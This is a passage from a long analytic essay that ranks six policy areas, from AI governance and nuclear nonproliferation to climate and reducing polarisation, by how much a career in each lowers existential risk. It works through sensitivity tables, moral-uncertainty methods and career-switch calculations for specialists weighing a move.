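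These bills are only a partial counterexample. The laws that pass easily concern harms that voters already recognise, and the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, which most directly addresses catastrophic risk, has not become law. However, each party is divided over testing and licensing, and companies lobby both, so party hostility is not the main obstacle to the bill. Making Republicans and Democrats like each other more would not resolve the divisions within each party or stop the lobbying.

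Agreement between parties can also be dangerous. In 1964 Congress authorised the use of force in Vietnam with only two dissenting votes, after a naval incident that the administration had misreported. A hostile opposition has a motive to find such mistakes.

An invented example shows how large a risk factor polarisation might be. Suppose AI poses a 3 per cent existential risk, a federal law would reduce that by 0.3 percentage points, and severe polarisation lowers the law's chance of passing from 60 to 40 per cent. Polarisation then adds 0.06 points of risk. If it also makes a lasting American autocracy 4 percentage points more likely, and such an autocracy would add 1 point of existential risk, that adds another 0.04 points. The total is 0.1 points, about a thirtieth of the risk from AI.

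### Inputs for the yardstick

For democracy promotion, the table treats a lasting autocracy in a leading power as the risk factor. The central estimate is that this would add 1 percentage point of existential risk. Half of that comes from assuming that the autocracy would make a severe confrontation between great powers 20 percentage points more likely, and that such a confrontation would add 2.45 points of existential risk, the invented figure used earlier. The other half is the chance that the autocracy becomes permanent and worldwide.

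| Democracy promotion | Low | Central | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risk added by a lasting autocracy in a leading power | 0.05 points | 1 point | 5 points | Judgement |
| Average workforce over the decade | 200,000 | 50,000 | 10,000 | Judgement |
| Cut in the chance of such an autocracy from doubling that workforce for a decade | 0.1 points | 1 point | 3 points | Judgement, informed by the aid studies |
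| Cut in existential risk from 1,000 extra years of work | 0.00000004 points | 0.00003 points | 0.002 points | Calculated |

Under the central estimates, each of the 25 careers lowers existential risk by about one chance in 87 million. Half of that reduction comes from preventing a permanent dictatorship, so an assessor who has already credited AI governance with this benefit should count only the other half here. Work in a small country with no influence over AI or nuclear weapons would score far lower on this measure, even if it greatly improved the lives of the people there.

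The central figure for the risk added by polarisation comes from the example above. The workforce includes people who try to reduce hostility between parties, but not everyone who campaigns for bipartisan laws.

| Reducing polarisation | Low | Central | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risk added by severe polarisation | 0.01 points | 0.1 points | 0.5 points | Judgement |
| Average workforce over the decade | 20,000 | 5,000 | 1,000 | Judgement |
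| Share of that added risk removed by doubling that workforce for a decade | 0.1% | 0.5% | 3% | Judgement, informed by the experiments |
| Cut in existential risk from 1,000 extra years of work | 0.00000007 points | 0.00001 points | 0.002 points | Calculated |

Each career then lowers existential risk by about one chance in 175 million. The share removed is small because the effects of known treatments fade within weeks and rarely extend to the attitudes that threaten democracy. A change to a major platform's feed would last as long as the platform kept it and could reach hundreds of millions of people, so someone able to secure such a change could achieve much more than the average recruit.

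## Combining the estimates and testing the ranking

The table below lists the six appraisals' estimates of what 1,000 extra years of work would achieve. The last three columns give the reduction in existential risk as chances in a billion, so AI governance's central estimate of 0.006 percentage points appears as 60,000. The other columns show the central inputs.

| Policy area | Risk at stake | Workforce | Share removed by doubling it for a decade | Low | Central | High |
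|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI governance | 3% | 1,400 | 2% | 950 | 60,000 | 1,300,000 |
| Nuclear nonproliferation | 0.2% | 10,000 | 10% | 100 | 2,900 | 57,000 |
| Institution design | 1.9% | 20,000 | 1% | 1 | 1,600 | 220,000 |
| Democracy promotion | 1% | 50,000 | 1% | 0.4 | 290 | 22,000 |
| Climate | 0.1% | 100,000 | 10% | 0.1 | 140 | 4,800 |
| Reducing polarisation | 0.1% | 5,000 | 0.5% | 0.7 | 140 | 21,000 |

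For democracy promotion, the risk at stake is the extra risk that a lasting autocracy in a leading power would create, and the next percentage is how much the work reduces the chance of such an autocracy. The scores for institution design include the gain from reforms that become locked in.

On the central estimates, a year of work in AI governance achieves about 21 times as much as one in nuclear policy, 38 times as much as one in institution design, and over 400 times as much as one in climate policy. But the ranges overlap heavily. The high estimate for nuclear policy is 60 times the low estimate for AI governance.

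### Which changes reverse the order

The next table varies one input at a time and keeps the others at their central values. For each input, it compares the least favourable value from the appraisals with the value at which nuclear policy would overtake AI governance.

| Input | Central value | Least favourable to AI governance | Value that reverses the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risk from AI | 3% | 0.4% | 0.14% |
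| AI governance workforce | 1,400 | 3,000 | 30,000 |
| Share of AI risk removed by doubling | 2% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Existential risk from nuclear weapons | 0.2% | 0.6% | 4.2% |
| Nuclear workforce | 10,000 | 3,000 | 430 |
| Share of nuclear risk removed by doubling | 10% | 20% | Over 100%, so impossible |

None of the appraisals' values would reverse the ranking by itself. Some published estimates of AI risk are low enough to do so, such as the 0.12 per cent given by the sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's follow-up project. But people who doubt one danger tend to doubt the others, and if nuclear risk is only 0.07 per cent, as the superforecasters think, AI risk would have to be below 0.05 per cent to reverse the ranking.

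The size of the workforce affects the ranking less. 80,000 Hours says that fewer than 10,000 people work on reducing AI risks, and the central estimate assumes 3,000. If the true number were 10,000 and the same share worked on governance, AI governance would score 19,000, still more than six times nuclear policy's score.

Changing two inputs to their least favourable values can reverse the order, but only if one of them is the 0.4 per cent estimate of AI risk. For example, combining that estimate with a nuclear workforce of 3,000 puts nuclear policy slightly ahead.

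The assumption most likely to overturn the ranking is that AI governance does more good than harm. The 2 per cent in the table is a net figure, which could combine a 70 per cent chance of removing 5 per cent of the risk with a 30 per cent chance of adding 5 per cent. Nuclear policy ranks above AI governance if that chance of helping falls below 51 per cent. Anyone who agrees with Muehlhauser that most AI interventions are as likely to harm as to help should not rank the average AI policy job first, however large the risk, but could still choose one of the exceptions.

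The order below first place is much less secure. If 5,000 people work on institution design, rather than 20,000, its score rises to 6,200, more than double that of nuclear policy. In the bottom half, an assessor who credits AI governance with preventing a permanent dictatorship must halve the score for democracy promotion, which then ties with climate and polarisation at about 140. A climate specialist who found work as cost-effective as the best charity estimate would score well above all three. The table supports ranking one area at the top, two in the middle and three at the bottom, but not a strict order from first to sixth.

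### Averages and large ratios

A central guess can be far from the expected value. Suppose a project is equally likely to have an effect of 0.1 or 10. Someone thinking in multiples would call 1 the middle, since it is ten times the lower figure and a tenth of the higher one. But the expected value is 5.05, because the good outcome is 9 units above the middle and the bad one is only 0.9 below.

Expected value is an average, so the high column deserves some weight. If the low and high columns each get a 5 per cent chance and the central column 90 per cent, AI governance averages 120,000, nuclear policy 5,400 and institution design 12,000. Institution design moves into second place, and would even if each extreme had only a 1 per cent chance. The change comes almost entirely from its high estimate, which combines several generous judgements that no study supports. Averaging favours poorly understood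 areas because assessors with little evidence usually set a wide range.

The remedy is to shrink estimates towards a prior, meaning what one would have believed before doing the calculation. A ratio of 400 between two areas could reflect a real difference, or several errors that happen to point the same way. The area at the top of any list is also more likely than the others to owe its position to luck. If estimates and errors spread evenly on a scale of multiples, the corrected ratio is

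corrected ratio = (estimated ratio)^w, where w = s²/(s² + e²)

Here s is how much one expected areas to differ, and e is the typical error in the estimated ratio, both in powers of ten. If areas that survive a first screening typically differ by a factor of ten, and the estimated ratio is typically wrong by the same factor, then s and e are both 1, w is one half, and the corrected ratio is the square root of the estimated ratio. AI governance's lead over nuclear policy falls from a factor of 21 to under 5, and its lead over climate policy falls from over 400 to about 20. If errors are typically a factor of 100, w is one fifth and the leads fall to about 2 and 3.

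The correction gives a middle value rather than an average, and it assumes that all the ratios are equally unreliable. But the evidence is better for nuclear policy than for institution design, so the score for institution design should shrink more. This is a good reason to keep nuclear policy in second place despite the averages above.

In 2016, 80,000 Hours' scores implied that AI risk was over a thousand times as promising as health in developing countries, according to Effective Altruism Concepts' *80,000 Hours focus area recommendations*. The square-root correction would reduce that ratio to about 32. 80,000 Hours later stopped publishing numerical weights. It explained in an online discussion, *Should 80,000 Hours be more transparent about how they rank*, that the calculations had not been driving its views and suggested more precision than it had.

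### How published rankings compare

80,000 Hours still publishes an ordered list. As of January 2026, it had nine entries: power-seeking AI systems, extreme power concentration, engineered pandemics, a group of emerging challenges, great power conflict, factory farming, wild animal suffering, global health and climate change (Small Wars Journal, 2026). Nuclear weapons no longer have their own entry and are now included under great power conflict. *Great power conflict problem profile (summary and highlights)* explains that such conflict ranks below the top problems mainly because it seems less neglected and harder to solve.

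Only three of the six policy areas have a clear place on this list, and they come in the same order as in the combined table: AI, then conflict between nuclear powers, then climate. The agreement is weak evidence, since both rankings use similar risk estimates and favour neglected problems. 80,000 Hours stopped investigating problems unrelated to advanced AI in April 2025, so its views on the others will gradually go out of date.

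80,000 Hours attributes its order mainly to four assumptions:

- Artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most of what people can, may arrive very soon and have lasting effects.
- Existential and catastrophic risks deserve priority because of their extreme scale.
- Future generations matter, and present events can affect them.
- Problems are worth working on even when it is unclear what would help.

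Someone who rejects all four would rank AI lower and factory farming and global health higher. If they also give no moral weight to animals, global health might come first. But someone who rejects only the concern for future generations and animals, and still expects transformative AI by about 2030, could plausibly keep AI and engineered pandemics at the top because of the danger to people alive today.

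Formal models don't cover the six areas any better. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, released a cross-cause model in 2023 that compares global health, animal welfare and work on existential risk, but leaves out institutional reform. Users enter a range for each uncertain input, and the model draws 150,000 random combinations to show how widely the results vary. Work on existential risk had the highest expected value in the long run, but the estimate switched between positive and negative from one run to the next and stabilised only after billions of draws. The estimate depended almost entirely on when humanity's successors die out and how fast they spread through space.

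In May 2026 Rethink Priorities launched the Cross-Cause Fund, which uses a newer model to divide donations among specialist funds. These include separate funds for AI, nuclear weapons and biosecurity (Rethink Priorities, 2026). According to Rethink Priorities' *Methodology*, the Cross-Cause Fund does not yet cover climate or democracy, though the organisation hopes to add democracy and possibly climate.

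The new model can rank AI and nuclear work in the opposite order. In a worked example in Rethink Priorities' *How the Donor Compass model works*, a donor who cares about the far future and simply maximises expected value would score the nuclear fund at 1.1 × 10³¹ and the AI fund at 1.1 × 10³⁰. The nuclear fund's score is ten times the AI fund's, whereas the combined table puts AI governance 21 times ahead. The two comparisons aren't equivalent, because the fund scores concern particular grants and include technical AI safety, but the reversal is still a reason not to treat AI's lead as settled. Rethink Priorities also says in *Cross-Cause Fund* that it is less confident in how it divides money among the catastrophe funds than in the rest of its allocation, because the division depends on how much extinction risk comes from each danger.

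No published model compares all six areas on one scale. The combined table does, but it has to rely on judgement for many of its inputs, which is why its ranges are so wide.

### Attitudes to risk and to moral disagreement

In the same worked example, the scores depend heavily on whether a donor distrusts the most optimistic outcomes. Under one sceptical setting, a fund's simulated results count in full up to the 97.5th percentile. Above that, their weight drops quickly, to 1 per cent at the 99th percentile and zero by the 99.9th. The AI and nuclear scores both become negative, and the AI fund's loss is about 50 times the nuclear fund's, while the score for a global health fund falls by only about 1 per cent.

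To see why the reversal happens, suppose a project has a 2 per cent chance of doing 100 units of good, a 1 per cent chance of doing 100 units of harm, and otherwise no effect. Its expected value is 1 unit. If an assessor ignores the best 2 per cent of outcomes but keeps the worst, the expected value falls to minus 1. The sceptical setting also ignores more of the best outcomes than of the worst, so it treats work that could backfire badly as worse than doing nothing. Someone who distrusts extreme estimates in general should ignore both the best and the worst outcomes, but someone who thinks causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it has a reason to ignore only the best, and should prefer policies that are unlikely to backfire, such as failsafe reviews of nuclear systems.

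People are also unsure which moral view is right. Rethink Priorities uses 14 "worldviews", each combining moral weights, an attitude to risk and a view about how long effects last. Each worldview has a credence, the probability that it is correct. Five of them, with a combined credence of 30 per cent, give no weight to any effects more than a century away.

The method of combining worldviews can matter more than the credences. Suppose a donor with $10 million gives 80 per cent credence to the sceptical view above and 20 per cent to the view that maximises expected value. If the donor divides the money between the views in proportion to their credences, global health gets $8 million and biosecurity $2 million. If the donor instead averages the scores and funds the highest, biosecurity gets all $10 million, because a fifth of 10³¹ is vastly more than 20,000. Rethink Priorities uses six methods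 of combining views and averages their recommendations.

If a donor averages the scores, the view with the largest numbers determines the result, even if the donor thinks that view is probably wrong. Dividing the money among the views avoids this, but some of it may go to projects that are harmful according to the donor's other views. A career is harder to divide than a budget, so one practical compromise is to look for a job that ranks highly under several views, even if it ranks first under none of them.

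### The comparison without longtermism

Some readers will want to count only deaths in the coming decades. Applying the central workforce and tractability estimates to the 2022 tournament's forecasts gives a rough comparison. The comparison uses 8 billion deaths for human extinction and 800 million for any other catastrophe, the minimum under the tournament's definition.

| Lives saved by 1,000 extra years of work | Superforecasters' risk estimates | Specialists' risk estimates |
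|---|---|---|
| AI governance | 88,000 | 620,000 |
| Nuclear nonproliferation | 54,000 | 150,000 |

AI governance stays ahead, but by a factor of two to four instead of 21. Nuclear policy would overtake it, saving 120,000 lives on the superforecasters' estimates, if a typical nuclear catastrophe killed 2 billion people, as the famine models suggest it might. Climate policy, with a central estimate of 22,000 lives, is much closer to the top than it was under the existential-risk yardstick. Institution design and democracy promotion also have present benefits that a count of catastrophe deaths doesn't include, such as better public services and protection from arbitrary arrest, and some people would choose them for these benefits alone.

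Shulman and Thornley reach a similar conclusion about catastrophes from a government's perspective. They combine Ord's figures for AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war, and get at least a 17 per cent chance of a global catastrophe within a century, or about 1.85 per cent per decade. An American would then have about a 1 per cent chance of dying in one in the next ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

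For their cautious estimate of $646 billion in benefits, they assume that their package of measures lowers the risk by only 0.1 percentage points. They consider 0.5 points more realistic, which would make the benefits over five times the cost. If they also value each life at $11.8 million instead of $7 million and discount at 3 per cent a year instead of 7, the benefits are over 20 times the cost.

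This is a strong case for government spending, but it does not rank AI against nuclear policy. Most of the money would go on pandemics, including $10.4 billion a year to monitor water for new pathogens. Shulman and Thornley allow up to $10 billion over the decade for AI and about the same for nuclear measures. On the cautious assumptions, $10 billion is worth spending if it lowers the chance of a global catastrophe by only 0.0016 percentage points, or about one in 65,000. Spending in either area could plausibly reduce the risk by that much, so a government should fund both.

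Shulman and Thornley argue that a policy based on cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much as one based on longtermism. The main exceptions are projects that do little for people alive now, such as refuges designed to help survivors rebuild. Advocates of these projects have to persuade the public to care about the distant future. In the other areas, people motivated by the far future can usually support the same bill as people motivated by present lives.

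### If transformative AI arrives in 5, 15 or 40 years

Transformative AI means AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Much of this work has to be done before it arrives, and forecasts of when that will be have changed quickly. 80,000 Hours reports that the median Metaculus forecast for artificial general intelligence fell from 50 years away in 2020 to five.

The next table recalculates the central scores for three AI arrival dates, again as chances in a billion. The assumed delay before a year of work has an effect is two years in AI governance, three in nuclear policy, five in democracy promotion and polarisation, ten in institution design and twenty in climate policy. Work that reduces the danger from AI counts only if it takes effect before AI arrives. Protection against other dangers counts only for the years before then, because AI is assumed to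 change the world too much for the old measures to matter. If AI takes 40 years to arrive, institutional reforms are assumed to keep 70 per cent of their value, roughly as ordinary laws would, while AI rules, democratic gains and changes in attitudes keep only a quarter. All these figures are judgements.

| Policy area | AI in 5 years | AI in 15 years | AI in 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI governance | 18,000 | 60,000 | 15,000 |
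| Nuclear nonproliferation | 10 | 300 | 1,400 |
| Institution design, without lock-in | 0 | 1,100 | 1,600 |
| Democracy promotion | 0 | 290 | 70 |
| Climate | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| Reducing polarisation | 0 | 140 | 40 |

If AI arrives in five years, four of the six areas pay off too late to count. AI governance also loses value, because only the first three years of a ten-year programme have an effect in time. If AI arrives in 15 years, climate policy is still too slow, but half the work on institution design pays off before then. If it arrives in 40 years, AI governance is only about nine times as valuable as institution design, and the slower progress might also make AI less dangerous. If the risk fell from 3 to 1 per cent, AI governance would score about 5,000, less than four times the score for nuclear policy.

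The assumption that nuclear measures stop mattering when AI arrives is a strong one. A country about to fall permanently behind might threaten a pre-emptive attack, and 80,000 Hours suggests Russia could do this. If a quarter of the century's nuclear risk fell in the months around AI's arrival, nuclear policy would score about 150 in the five-year case and 950 in the fifteen-year case. AI governance would still score far higher, but a crisis hotline would be worth much more than the table implies.

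Rethink Priorities makes a milder adjustment, cutting the value of all work outside AI by 40 per cent. A staff member set the figure after informally asking several people who work on AI and on comparing causes. The staff member reported that raising the cut to 90 per cent would move little extra money to AI, because the fund's other settings, such as attitudes to risk, limit how much AI work receives.

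Climate policy is by far the most sensitive to when transformative AI arrives. Someone convinced that transformative AI is at least 40 years away should give climate policy much more weight than someone who expects transformative AI by 2031, though climate policy still scores low as a way of preventing existential catastrophe.

### Whether anyone can foresee distant effects

All these calculations assume we can say something useful about the far future. In 2016 the philosopher Hilary Greaves distinguished two kinds of ignorance about it. An example of the first is helping someone across a road, which delays traffic slightly and can change who meets whom and which children are born. A later tyrant might exist only because of that delay, but so might a great scientist. We have no reason to expect one more than the other, so the unknown effects cancel out.

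The harder kind of uncertainty, which Greaves calls complex cluelessness, arises when there are real reasons on both sides and no clear way to weigh them. A law that delays a careful AI developer might give it time for safety work or let a careless rival overtake it. Putting a 70 per cent chance on the good outcome can hide that 45 per cent would be just as easy to defend, even though the law's estimated effect is positive at 70 per cent and negative at 45.

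One response is to drop distant effects whose direction is unknown, as in some of Rethink Priorities' worldviews. Another is to prefer actions that most of the arguments favour. In the 2024 nuclear survey, for example, no participant thought that failsafe reviews or a crisis communications network would increase the risk. Within AI governance, better security against theft and an exchange of accident reports look safer than a strict licensing scheme. A third response is to build up knowledge and skilled staff that could serve several purposes once the direction of the effects is clearer. But this only postpones the problem, because someone eventually has to decide how to use them.

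Complex cluelessness therefore matters more for choosing a project than for choosing a policy area. It would be a reason to choose nuclear policy over AI governance only for someone who couldn't find an AI project with a clear direction.

In *The scope of longtermism*, Thorstad accepts that effects on the far future sometimes determine which option is best, but thinks such cases are rarer than longtermists suppose. As possible effects get larger, their probability may fall faster than their value rises. If the long-run effects of an action follow a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of ten lives, the chance of saving more than 50 is below one in a million, and the chance of saving billions is too small to matter. Possible benefits and harms can also cancel out in expectation, and people may be unaware of the options that would help the future most. Thorstad thinks tracking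 asteroids may avoid all three problems, because astronomers understand the danger and can measure progress.

Longtermists can reply that the effect of preventing extinction lasts by its nature, whereas the effects of most actions do not. Thorstad also offers the bell curve only as an example. But the objection rightly puts the burden of proof on those who claim lasting effects. It is most serious for the locked-in gains from institution design, which require both a lasting effect and a known direction. It matters less for AI and nuclear policy, where the estimated benefits are large even if effects beyond this century are ignored.

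### Tiny probabilities of vast value

Maximizing expected value can mean giving up a certain good for a tiny chance of an enormous one. This is true of both Tarsney's model and Rethink Priorities' scores, because most of the value in each comes from unlikely futures with immense populations. Some philosophers, including Bradley Monton, respond that people may ignore sufficiently small probabilities, while others, such as Hayden Wilkinson, defend taking them into account. If each small drop in probability is worth accepting for a much larger prize, a series of such trades leads from a sure thing to a very long shot. Anyone who refuses the long shot has to reject one of the trades, even though it looks as good as the others.

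A cut-off also gives odd results when many people contribute to the same goal. On the central estimates, one career in AI governance lowers existential risk by about one chance in 420,000, and one in nuclear policy by one in 8.7 million. With a cut-off of one in a million, only the AI governance career would count. But ten nuclear careers together lower the risk by one in 870,000, so they would count as a group. It seems wrong for the value of the work to depend on whether people assess it separately or together.

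Making a small individual contribution is also different from betting on a tiny probability. A 3 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe is not tiny, and governments regularly value safety rules that lower each person's risk of death by one in 10,000. The worry applies more strongly to estimates of how much is at stake, such as 10²⁴ future lives. Someone who distrusts those estimates can leave them out and use the comparison based on present deaths, where AI and nuclear policy still do well.

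### When to spread effort across areas

Rethink Priorities argues that putting all resources into one cause requires more confidence about morality, risk and the effects of our actions than anyone should have. Diminishing returns give a large group another reason to split its resources. With the central inputs and logarithmic returns, AI governance would have to grow from 1,400 to about 30,000 people before another recruit could achieve as much in nuclear policy. The square-root correction reduces AI governance's lead and lowers that figure to about 6,500. A foundation or government that could bring in thousands of people should therefore support both areas. One graduate makes almost no difference to the size of either field, so need not divide a career between them because of diminishing returns.

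Budgets reach this point sooner when two options are close in value. In Rethink Priorities' worked example, the donor who maximises expected value would give all of the first $10 million to biosecurity. With $100 million, the donor would give $60 million to biosecurity and $40 million to nuclear work, because the nuclear fund is almost as good and each fund becomes less effective as it receives more money.

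A group can also benefit from exploring. Suppose 100 people each do one unit of good a year in their present area and plan to work for ten years. They send five of them to spend two years investigating another area, which loses at most 10 units. If there is a 10 per cent chance that the new area is three times as productive, and all 100 then move there for the remaining eight years, they gain 1,600 units. The expected gain is 160 units, sixteen times the maximum loss. Diminishing returns would reduce this gain, but exploration is still worthwhile if others will act on what the explorers find, though someone who explores alone and tells nobody gains much less.

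Similarly, 80,000 Hours wants a majority of its audience to aim for one of its top problems, but does not think everyone should work on the one or two it ranks highest.

Variety is useful within an area too. Rethink Priorities notes that in policy work, one organisation's mistake can damage related efforts, particularly when several groups try to influence the same government. If ten AI groups all back one bill, all ten efforts fail if the bill fails or does harm. A funder can reduce this risk by also supporting groups that work in another country, with another party or on technical standards.

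## Choosing a job: fit, experience and timing

The area scores describe an average recruit in an average post. On the central estimates, a year of work in AI governance achieves 21 times as much as a year in nuclear policy, or about 4.5 times as much after the square-root correction, but two jobs in the same area can differ by more than that.

80,000 Hours has estimated that US federal spending comes to $4.6 million a year for each employee in Washington and $142 million for each senior executive or political appointee, 31 times as much. The estimates count the same dollars at every level, so they are only a crude guide to influence. In a simple model of promotion, the average Washington employee spends 6 per cent of a career in the senior ranks. If influence is proportional to budget, those years account for about two-thirds of the career's expected influence.

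The expected value of applying for a job therefore depends on the area, the post and the person:

expected impact = p × (area value × influence × fit × years) + (1 − p) × fallback

Here p is the chance of getting the job. Influence is relative to the average job in the same area, and fit is relative to other people who might fill the job. The fallback is what the person would achieve if the application failed.

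Suppose someone has offers in both areas, so p is 1, and AI governance is worth 4.5 times as much as nuclear policy. The AI post is junior, with half the usual influence, and the person would be slightly below average in it, with a fit of 0.8. Ten years there are worth 18 units. The nuclear post has twice the usual influence and the person's fit is 1.5, so ten years there are worth 30 units, which makes it the better job even though AI governance is the more valuable area.

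### How much people differ

Personal fit is how productive a person would be in a role, compared with others who might fill it. The EA Forum's *Personal fit* defines it as a ratio, so a person with a fit of 2 would achieve twice as much as the other likely candidates.

In many ordinary jobs, the most productive tenth of workers produce about a quarter of the output, or about three times as much per person as the rest, according to 80,000 Hours' research review *How much do people differ in productivity?* (2021). Differences are larger in complex work. 80,000 Hours' *How to find the right career for you* cites a study of leaders in several fields in which the top tenth made about half of all contributions, or nine times as many per person as the rest.

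Researchers disagree about how extreme the differences in job performance are. A 2012 paper proposed that performance follows a power law, in which a few people produce most of the output. Spain, Credé and colleagues (2017) argue in *Is individual job performance distributed according to a power law?* that the evidence does not support this claim. Luck also matters and can produce very unequal results, as in a lottery where every ticket has the same chance of winning.

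It is hard to say where policy work falls on this range, because many people contribute to each law. One reason to expect large differences is that a policy often has to pass a series of steps. Suppose a rule has to pass ten steps, from drafting to legal clearance, and a mistake at any of them makes it fail. An official who gets each step right 90 per cent of the time succeeds with about 35 per cent of rules, while one who manages 95 per cent succeeds with about 60 per cent.

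Fit is also hard to predict. In the analysis of hiring methods that 80,000 Hours uses, the correlation with later job performance was 0.42 for structured interviews, 0.33 for short samples of real work and 0.19 for unstructured interviews. Someone who scores one standard deviation above average on the best of these tests should therefore expect to perform about 0.4 standard deviations above average in the job. Similarly, someone who guesses they would be four times as good in one role as in another should lower that estimate, perhaps to twice as good. Years of experience had a correlation of 0.07, so a long career is weak evidence of fit unless it includes achievements.

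### Who would do the job otherwise

Replaceability is how much a role's impact would change if the next most likely candidate filled it. An example on the EA Forum is a surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations that another surgeon would probably have performed instead.

Even in a large pool of applicants, the top candidate can be hard to replace. 80,000 Hours' *How replaceable are the top candidates in large hiring rounds?* (2019) used a simple simulation to compare applicants' ability. When ability followed a bell curve, the gap between the best two applicants shrank to about 0.3 standard deviations as the pool grew. When a few people were far better than the rest, the gap widened, so the top candidate became harder to replace. But the gap between the tenth and eleventh applicants was only a twentieth of the gap between the first two, so the person who gets the last available place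 in a fellowship is easy to replace even when the top candidate is not.

The value of taking a post also depends on what the runner-up does next. Suppose the winner would do 100 units of good in the post and the runner-up 90. If the runner-up takes another job in the field and does 60 units of good there, the winner's decision to accept adds 70 units, minus whatever the winner would have done elsewhere. If the runner-up leaves the field, it adds only 10, minus the same amount. The area scores assume that each recruit makes the workforce larger, so they overstate the value of taking a post that would otherwise have been filled equally well by someone who now has to leave the field.

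Comparative advantage matters when people can coordinate. Suppose Ana would do 10 units of good in an AI post and 9 in a nuclear one, while Ben would do 8 and 3. Ana is better at both jobs, but the total is highest, at 17 units, if Ana takes the nuclear post and Ben the AI one. Ana should do this only if Ben will take the AI post, because otherwise Ana would do more good in AI.

### When to invest in career capital

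Career capital is the skills, contacts, credentials and reputation that increase a person's later impact. 80,000 Hours' *Career capital* adds character, and also savings, which let people take risks such as a long job search.

The value of training or study depends on how long a person can use it. Someone with five years left who spends one of them on training and becomes 30 per cent more productive produces more overall, because four years at 1.3 times their earlier output equal 5.2 years at the old rate. They would break even with a gain of 25 per cent. A two-year degree would have to make the same person 67 per cent more productive to break even, but someone with forty years left would need a gain of only about 5 per cent from that degree.

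Many experienced people overestimate how much preparation they need to move into policy. 80,000 Hours often meets people with a graduate degree or long work experience who think they must take a policy degree first, but it says that several months of reading and meeting people, followed by direct applications, are usually enough. One nurse with eight years of experience joined a technology policy fellowship and was working on congressional hearings about the origins of COVID-19 in under two years, though one example doesn't show that such a move is likely.

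### A nuclear specialist with 15 years left

A nuclear specialist with 15 working years left would produce 15 units of work by staying in the field, where one unit is a year of nuclear work at their present productivity.

Moving to AI governance takes a year of trying, with a 40 per cent chance of success. Success means two years at 10 per cent of present productivity, including the year of trying, and 13 at 50 per cent. That makes 6.7 productive years. A drop to 50 per cent is what happens when someone twice as good as the average nuclear analyst becomes an average AI analyst. Failure means returning to nuclear policy with 14 years left. If AI work is worth V times as much per unit of productivity, moving is better when

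0.4 × 6.7V + 0.6 × 14 > 15

which requires V to be more than about 2.5. In general,

threshold = (1/p + years left after failure) ÷ productive years after success

| Assumption changed | Threshold for V |
|---|---|
| None | 2.5 |
| Chance of success is 20% | 2.8 |
| Chance of success is 80% | 2.3 |
| Productivity after two years is 25% | 4.8 |
| Productivity after two years is 100% | 1.3 |
| The specialist returns at half of former productivity after failure | 4.0 |
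| Only the next five years count | 3.8 |
| Only the next five years count and the chance of success is 20% | 5.3 |

The chance that a move succeeds makes surprisingly little difference over 15 years, because a failed move takes up only one of those years. Productivity after the move matters much more. Being able to return to the previous employer also matters much more, which is a reason to ask for unpaid leave or a secondment instead of resigning.

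The central ratio of 21 is far above the threshold of 2.5, and the corrected ratio of 4.5 is still well above it. But if errors in the area scores are typically a factor of 100, the corrected ratio falls to about 2 and the specialist should stay. A specialist whose present post has twice the influence of the AI posts on offer should also stay, because that halves the corrected ratio to about 2.3.

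If only the next five years count, staying yields 5 units, success yields 1.7 productive years and failure leaves four years, which gives the threshold of 3.8. The ratio to compare with it depends on why the horizon is short. Someone who plans to retire in five years should use the usual 4.5, which narrowly favors moving. Someone who expects transformative AI in five years should use a higher ratio, because most nuclear work would then have its effect too late. In that scenario, AI governance scored about 120 times as much as nuclear policy, even assuming that a quarter of the nuclear risk falls around AI's arrival. The square root of 120 is about 11, so the case for moving is stronger than it is over 15 years.

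### Three other starting points

A climate official with 25 years left might have a 30 per cent chance of entering AI governance and reach 40 per cent of present productivity there. The official should then try to move if the ratio between the two areas is above 2.9, and the corrected ratio is about 20. But if the official's present post, perhaps in an international forest negotiation, is eight times as influential as the average climate job, the ratio falls to 2.5 and staying is slightly better. An official who cares mainly about lives saved this century also has a weaker reason to move, because AI governance leads climate policy by only about four to one on the superforecasters' estimates.

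A democracy-aid worker who lost a job in the American cuts has no post to give up. If this person has 20 working years left and spends one of them looking for work in either field, a democracy post would yield 19 units, and an AI post would yield 9.2 productive years if productivity again reaches 50 per cent. If the two searches are equally likely to succeed, AI is the better target when V is above 2.1. The corrected ratio is about 14, so the AI search would be better even if it were only a sixth as likely to succeed. The worker can also apply for both kinds of job at once and compare real offers. How long the search can last depends on savings, and it may be better to take a tolerable job after four months than to wait fourteen for a perfect one.

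An early-career generalist has little expertise to lose, so the threshold is close to 1 and the policy area should count for more. However, the first job will probably not last long. Average earnings in the United States more than double between age 25 and their peak, which suggests that most of this person's impact will come later. The best first job is often the one with the best mentor and the widest contacts, as long as it leads towards a promising area.

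### Jobs that join two areas

A specialist can sometimes work on AI without starting again. Someone who understands nuclear command systems could help governments decide which tasks in those systems AI should never perform. If the specialist stays 90 per cent as productive and doesn't have to spend a year searching, the new work has to be only 1.1 times as valuable as the present job to justify the move.

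By the median estimates of experts in the 2024 nuclear survey, a $500 million campaign for limits on AI in nuclear command would remove about 2 per cent of the risk of nuclear catastrophe, somewhat less than the same money would achieve for the crisis communications network or failsafe reviews. So the work is not clearly better than other nuclear projects at preventing nuclear war. Its extra value comes from the knowledge of AI and the contacts that the specialist gains, which would make a later move easier.

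Former weapons inspectors could help verify agreements to limit AI, because they know how states hide things. *AI Policy Fellowship Spring 2027*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), lists verification technology among the fellowship's main subjects. Democracy specialists could design checks on officials who control powerful AI. Climate officials' knowledge of electricity is also relevant, because data centres use a lot of it. They might do more to prevent a catastrophe by using power records to find undeclared data centres than by setting data centres' power prices, which would do little.

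### The market for AI policy jobs in 2026

The US government is the largest single source of influence over AI companies, and its AI work is spread across many offices. 80,000 Hours' *The US AI policy landscape* recommends several in the White House, including the National Security Council and the budget office, though few people start their careers there. In the Commerce Department, one bureau runs chip export controls and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests models. Congressional staff write laws and budgets, and many of their jobs require only a bachelor's degree.

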